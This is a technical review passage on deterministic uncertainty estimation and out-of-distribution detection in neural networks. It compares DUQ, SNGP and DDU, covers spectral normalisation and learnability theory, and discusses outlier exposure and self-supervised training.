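Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so evidence against one class always counts in favour of the others. The K_c values have no such constraint and can all be close to zero. Training treats each K_c as the probability that the input belongs to class c and adds up the resulting log-losses. Each class's centroid is a moving average of W_c f(x) over that class's training examples.

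This loss pulls training examples towards their centroids but doesn't determine where unfamiliar inputs end up. Feature collapse could still place them on a centroid, so van Amersfoort and colleagues added a gradient penalty.

### One-sided and two-sided penalties

Let S(x) be the sum of all the K_c values. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇S, lists how fast S changes with each input number. The penalty can take two forms:

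- one-sided: λ max(0, ‖∇S‖² − 1)
- two-sided: λ (‖∇S‖² − 1)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The one-sided penalty only limits how fast the output can change, so it does nothing to prevent collapse. It is zero for a constant function, whose gradient is zero. It is also zero at the training examples for a function that is flat around each one and changes only in the gaps between classes. Unlike a constant function, this function can classify. The two-sided penalty is λ per example for both functions.

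On points arranged in two interlocking crescents, the network with the one-sided penalty stayed confident in some regions away from the data, much as it did with no penalty. With the two-sided penalty, it was confident only near the data.

Even so, van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the two-sided penalty speculative. They acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible, because the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient. In the example with two Gaussian features, suppose S rises with x₁ at a slope of 1 and does not depend on x₂. The gradient is then (1, 0) and the penalty is zero, yet S is the same for (1, 0) and (1, 1000). A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, so a slope that satisfies the penalty in one direction leaves the other 3,071 directions unconstrained.

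The formula also conflicts slightly with a perfect fit. Each K_c peaks at its centroid and is flat there, so an example exactly at its centroid and far from all other centroids incurs almost the full penalty.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried penalising changes in the representation itself, which seems more direct. They used random projections because the exact calculation takes a lot of computation, and got good results on the crescents but not on larger data sets. An invertible network, which cannot lose information, also worked on the crescents, but on larger images they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from it.

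### Mixed results for DUQ

The next table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of the SVHN collection as unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 94.1% | 0.906 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 94.2% | 0.861 |
| DUQ with λ = 0.5 | 93.2% | 0.927 |
| Five softmax networks, averaged | 95.2% | 0.933 |

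The penalty raised DUQ's AUROC by 0.066, but two thirds of that gain made up for what DUQ had lost by replacing the softmax. Compared with an ordinary network, DUQ gained 0.021 in AUROC and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. The ensemble of five averaged networks did better than DUQ on both measures. DUQ makes predictions about four times as fast as the ensemble, but a training epoch takes about as long, at 103 seconds against 105. Without the penalty, a DUQ epoch took 27 seconds.

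When the familiar images were of clothing (FashionMNIST) and the unfamiliar ones were handwritten digits (MNIST), the penalty made little difference. A softmax network scored 0.843, and DUQ without the penalty scored 0.948. A weak penalty (λ = 0.05) raised DUQ's score to 0.955, a gain no larger than the standard deviation between runs, and λ = 0.5 lowered it to 0.932. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9% at the strongest setting. The distance-based output produced nearly all the improvement on clothing, whereas on CIFAR-10 it made detection worse until the penalty was added. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that photographs vary more within each class, so training pushes the network harder to collapse different images onto one centroid.

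λ is hard to choose because tuning for accuracy alone tends to give a weak penalty, and developers normally have no sample of the unfamiliar inputs the network will meet. For clothing images, the researchers tuned λ on a third dataset, of printed letters. For CIFAR-10, they chose the λ at which the network's uncertainty best separated correct from incorrect answers on familiar images, which requires no outside data.

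### Bounding distances from both sides

A stronger requirement covers every direction at once. A representation h is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖.

The upper bound makes h smooth, and the lower bound makes it sensitive. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 apart, so with L₁ = 0.1 their representations must be at least 100 apart.

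Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, use the structure of residual networks to approximate this condition. Each block of such a network adds a correction g to its input, giving x + g(x). Suppose g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α, with α below 1. Then the correction can cancel at most a fraction α of the distance between two inputs, and at least (1 − α)‖x − x′‖ remains. By the same reasoning, the distance grows to at most (1 + α)‖x − x′‖. Over k blocks, the bounds are

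L₁ = (1 − α)ᵏ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᵏ.

Liu and colleagues use spectral normalisation to control α. The spectral norm of a table of weights is the largest factor by which the table can stretch a vector. After each training step, the procedure estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a limit c, multiplies the weights by c divided by the norm.

They object to using DUQ's penalty in this kind of network. If a block's slope must be exactly 1, training can push the correction g towards zero, and the block then merely copies its input.

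In practice, however, the guarantee from spectral normalisation is weak. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, a distance can still shrink to a thousandth of its original size or grow 58-fold. Developers also often set the limit, c, above 1. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses c = 3, and the argument then gives no positive lower bound unless other parts of the block shrink the signal. Liu and colleagues explain that c has to be adjustable because dropout and batch normalisation, which rescale signals inside the network, also change how much a block stretches distances.

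The lower bound also cannot hold for all possible images if the representation has fewer dimensions than the input, because no continuous function can map 3,072 dimensions into 512 without giving some different inputs the same output. It can hold at best on a smaller set, such as natural photographs. Liu and colleagues cite results showing that mapping to far fewer dimensions can approximately preserve distances.

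### A Gaussian process as the last layer

Preserved distances help only if the output layer uses them. Liu and colleagues' full method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), therefore replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process gives a range of plausible values for each logit instead of a single value, and the range is wider for inputs whose representations are farther from those of the training examples. SNGP averages the softmax over this range, so its predictions become less confident far from the training data.

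One argument for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs is based on the worst case. If nothing is known about the label, giving each of ten classes a probability of 10% guarantees a log-loss of 2.30. Any other prediction gives some class less than 10%, so the loss is higher if that class is correct.

The table shows results for the two parts of SNGP separately, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. A perfect score is 1, but the chance level depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, so these scores are not comparable with AUROCs.

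| Network | Against SVHN | Against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| Ten ordinary networks, averaged | 0.964 | 0.888 |

Each part helped on its own, and the combination did best. SNGP's accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 96.0% for the ordinary network, and it took about a sixth of the ensemble's time per image. Liu and colleagues also tested the method on text. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise which of 150 services a user was asking for, then mixed in requests that matched none of them. SNGP detected these with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.897 for ordinary fine-tuning.

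The gap on SVHN probably overstates the benefit. The researchers used an uncertainty measure they had found to work better for distance-based models, and the ordinary network scored much closer in later comparisons.

### Fitting densities after training

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether a special output layer is needed. Their method, DDU, trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax, then fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the representations of the training images. DDU counts a new image as unusual if its representation has a low density under all these Gaussians combined.

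Keeping the softmax alongside the density helps separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Some familiar inputs are ambiguous, like a 3 that could be an 8, and more data will not resolve the ambiguity. DUQ can confuse such an input with an unfamiliar one, since a representation halfway between two centroids may be far from both. Mukhoti and colleagues added many ambiguous digits to MNIST and used images of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax uncertainty separated the digits from the clothing with an AUROC of 0.830, while the density in the same network reached 0.999.

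They also reran the earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using a larger network than van Amersfoort and colleagues had and averaging 25 runs.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
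| Five softmax networks | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DUQ now did worse than the plain softmax on all three collections, and SNGP no longer beat the ensemble on any of them. Both older methods had compared better with these baselines in the papers that introduced them, so some of DDU's advantage will probably shrink too when other researchers test it. On ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen to mislead ImageNet classifiers, DDU scored only 0.594 with a ResNet-50, while the softmax scored 0.507, which is close to chance.

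It is unclear how much of DDU's success comes from spectral normalisation. Removing it lowered the density score from 0.979 to 0.961 against SVHN and from 0.913 to 0.909 against CIFAR-100. Fitting the Gaussians contributed at least as much to the improvement over the softmax as spectral normalisation did. In VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the density score reached only about 0.89 against SVHN, with or without spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that sensitivity from the residual connections matters more than smoothness.

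That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. VGG-16 was also less accurate (93.6%), and less accurate classifiers tend to be worse detectors anyway. Residual connections do not guarantee sensitivity by themselves, since a block that adds g(x) = −x to its input outputs zero for every input. The gain from spectral normalisation was also not negligible for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where it raised the density score against Tiny ImageNet from 0.781 to 0.831.

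### Calibration and later evaluations

Benchmarks of this kind measure how well a method detects images from another collection. A user may care more about whether the network's answer is still right. For that purpose, a classifier's uncertainty should track its error rate, rising only slightly if light snow barely affects accuracy and steeply if heavy snow causes many errors. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and related methods on images that changed gradually, including street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. The methods could handle this larger task and detected unfamiliar inputs well, but their uncertainty predicted errors poorly as conditions changed. For some of the techniques, regularisation strength was also only weakly related to performance, which counts against the idea that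 more sensitivity means better detection.

These methods are still current. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes DUQ and DDU. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single model, but notes that SNGP doesn't capture uncertainty across the different solutions that separate training runs might find.

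Recent results are more mixed. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) reports that a version of SNGP had a correlation of 0.65 with the quantity it was meant to estimate, much better than a related method that also puts a Gaussian process on top of a network. Spectral normalisation may be the reason, but it also regularises the network, much as weight decay does, so the advantage need not come from preserved distances. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) compares methods for predicting which particles stay on a stable path in an accelerator. In one configuration, DDU was accurate overall but unexpectedly uncertain about particles well inside the stable region, while a variant of SNGP was uncertain mainly at the boundary, as expected. Although this is only one case, it shows that an input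 can have low density in the representation without being difficult to predict.

In *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) argue that DUQ and SNGP remain prone to collapse because their earlier layers are conventional. Their own network instead uses distances to centroids in several successive layers. Their first attempts failed because the network learned centroids for all the classes but one and mapped the remaining class to zero. Inputs far from all the data also map to zero, so the network confidently assigned them to that class.

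Khanna and colleagues added a factor that weakens all later signals when an input is far from every centroid. Training then made some centroids so wide that no input counted as far away, so they added a term that penalizes wide centroids. The final version was competitive with common detectors. They also used it on top of a pretrained network, where it can use only the differences that the pretrained representation preserves.

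### Which changes should count

A method that preserved distances perfectly would flag (1, 1000) whether x₂ were a medical reading, where the warning would be useful, or the temperature of a distant planet, where it would be useless. No penalty computed from the training data can distinguish these cases, because they differ only in what the feature means.

A developer could express this knowledge in the distance itself, for instance as

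(x₁ − x₁′)² + w(x₂ − x₂′)²,

with w = 1 for the medical reading and w = 0 for the planet. Leaving w out is also a choice. If someone records the temperature in thousands of degrees instead of degrees, the same difference shrinks from 1,000 to 1, and the input no longer looks unusual.

Postels and colleagues point out that, for images, spectral normalisation corresponds to Euclidean distance between pixel values. That distance can be a bad match for what people care about. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 5.5. Turning a black patch of 3 by 3 pixels white moves it only 5.2, though the patch could be a tumour. Liu and colleagues expect the two bounds to preserve meaningful differences rather than raw pixel distance, because the upper bound limits the response to meaningless perturbations. But both bounds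 apply equally to any two changes of the same size, so they cannot by themselves make the network respond more to the tumour than to the brightening.

Sensitivity to irrelevant changes also has a drawback, since the network must represent them and still classify correctly. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest building in invariances known to be appropriate. Their convolutional networks, for example, treat an object much the same wherever it appears in the picture.

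### When detection can be learned

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies the same difficulty as a problem in learning theory. It defines detection as learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best detector in its class for any familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a permitted set. Ordinary classification can meet such a standard for all distributions, but detection cannot because the algorithm trains only on familiar inputs.

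In the earlier example with familiar inputs centred on 0, ranking inputs by size had an AUROC of 0.92 when the unfamiliar inputs were centred on 2 and 0.08 when they were centred on −2. Reversing the ranking swaps these scores. If these are the only two detectors in the class, an algorithm must choose between them using familiar data that look the same in both cases, however many examples it has. Whatever it chooses, its scores in the two cases average 0.5, so in at least one of them it scores at least 0.42 below the better detector.

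This example depends on familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable in general when the two can overlap, and that ruling out overlap does not always make it learnable. For fully connected networks, if the only restriction is that the two kinds of input never overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. That number is finite for digital images, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result is little reassurance in practice.

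They also give conditions under which detection succeeds, such as when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the available detectors suit them. According to their theory, detection can work for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that researchers should design different detectors for different settings rather than expect a universal one.

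### Outlier examples and self-supervised training

Instead of choosing a distance, a developer can use outlier exposure to supply examples of what should raise an alarm.

Li and Košecká (2021), in *Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection*, took outlier examples from ordinary training images. They wanted to detect unknown objects on roads by labelling each pixel. They first tried DUQ's gradient penalty, but computing it for every pixel made the loss explode, and the penalty conflicted with batch normalisation. They then used the pixels along the edges of known objects as outliers, since these mix features of the object and the background, and trained the network to give them a value of zero for every class. In a two-dimensional demonstration, a network trained this way was highly confident only in the middle of each familiar cluster.

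Training with outliers makes a network sensitive to the changes that matter, but only to the extent that the outliers resemble the inputs it later receives. The networks that Hein and colleagues trained on noise became better at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar, but not CIFAR-100 images. Training with outliers can also reduce accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance has changed, as Li and colleagues found in 2025.

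Self-supervised training makes a network represent more of its input by giving it a task that needs no labels. One version adds a branch that reconstructs the image from an inner layer. Another, contrastive learning, trains the network to recognise two altered copies of one image as the same and to tell them apart from other images. Postels and colleagues list both as ways to prevent collapse without fixing a distance in advance. Mukhoti and colleagues objected in 2021 that contrastive training needs very large data sets and a lot of computation, but developers can now often start from a network someone else has pretrained.

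The training task still determines what the network can ignore. If the altered copies of an image differ in colour, contrastive training rewards the network for treating different colours alike, which is harmful when an odd colour is the sign that an input is unfamiliar. In 2025, Yang, Yu and Desell found a corresponding problem with facial expressions, where detectors trained without labels performed at about chance level.
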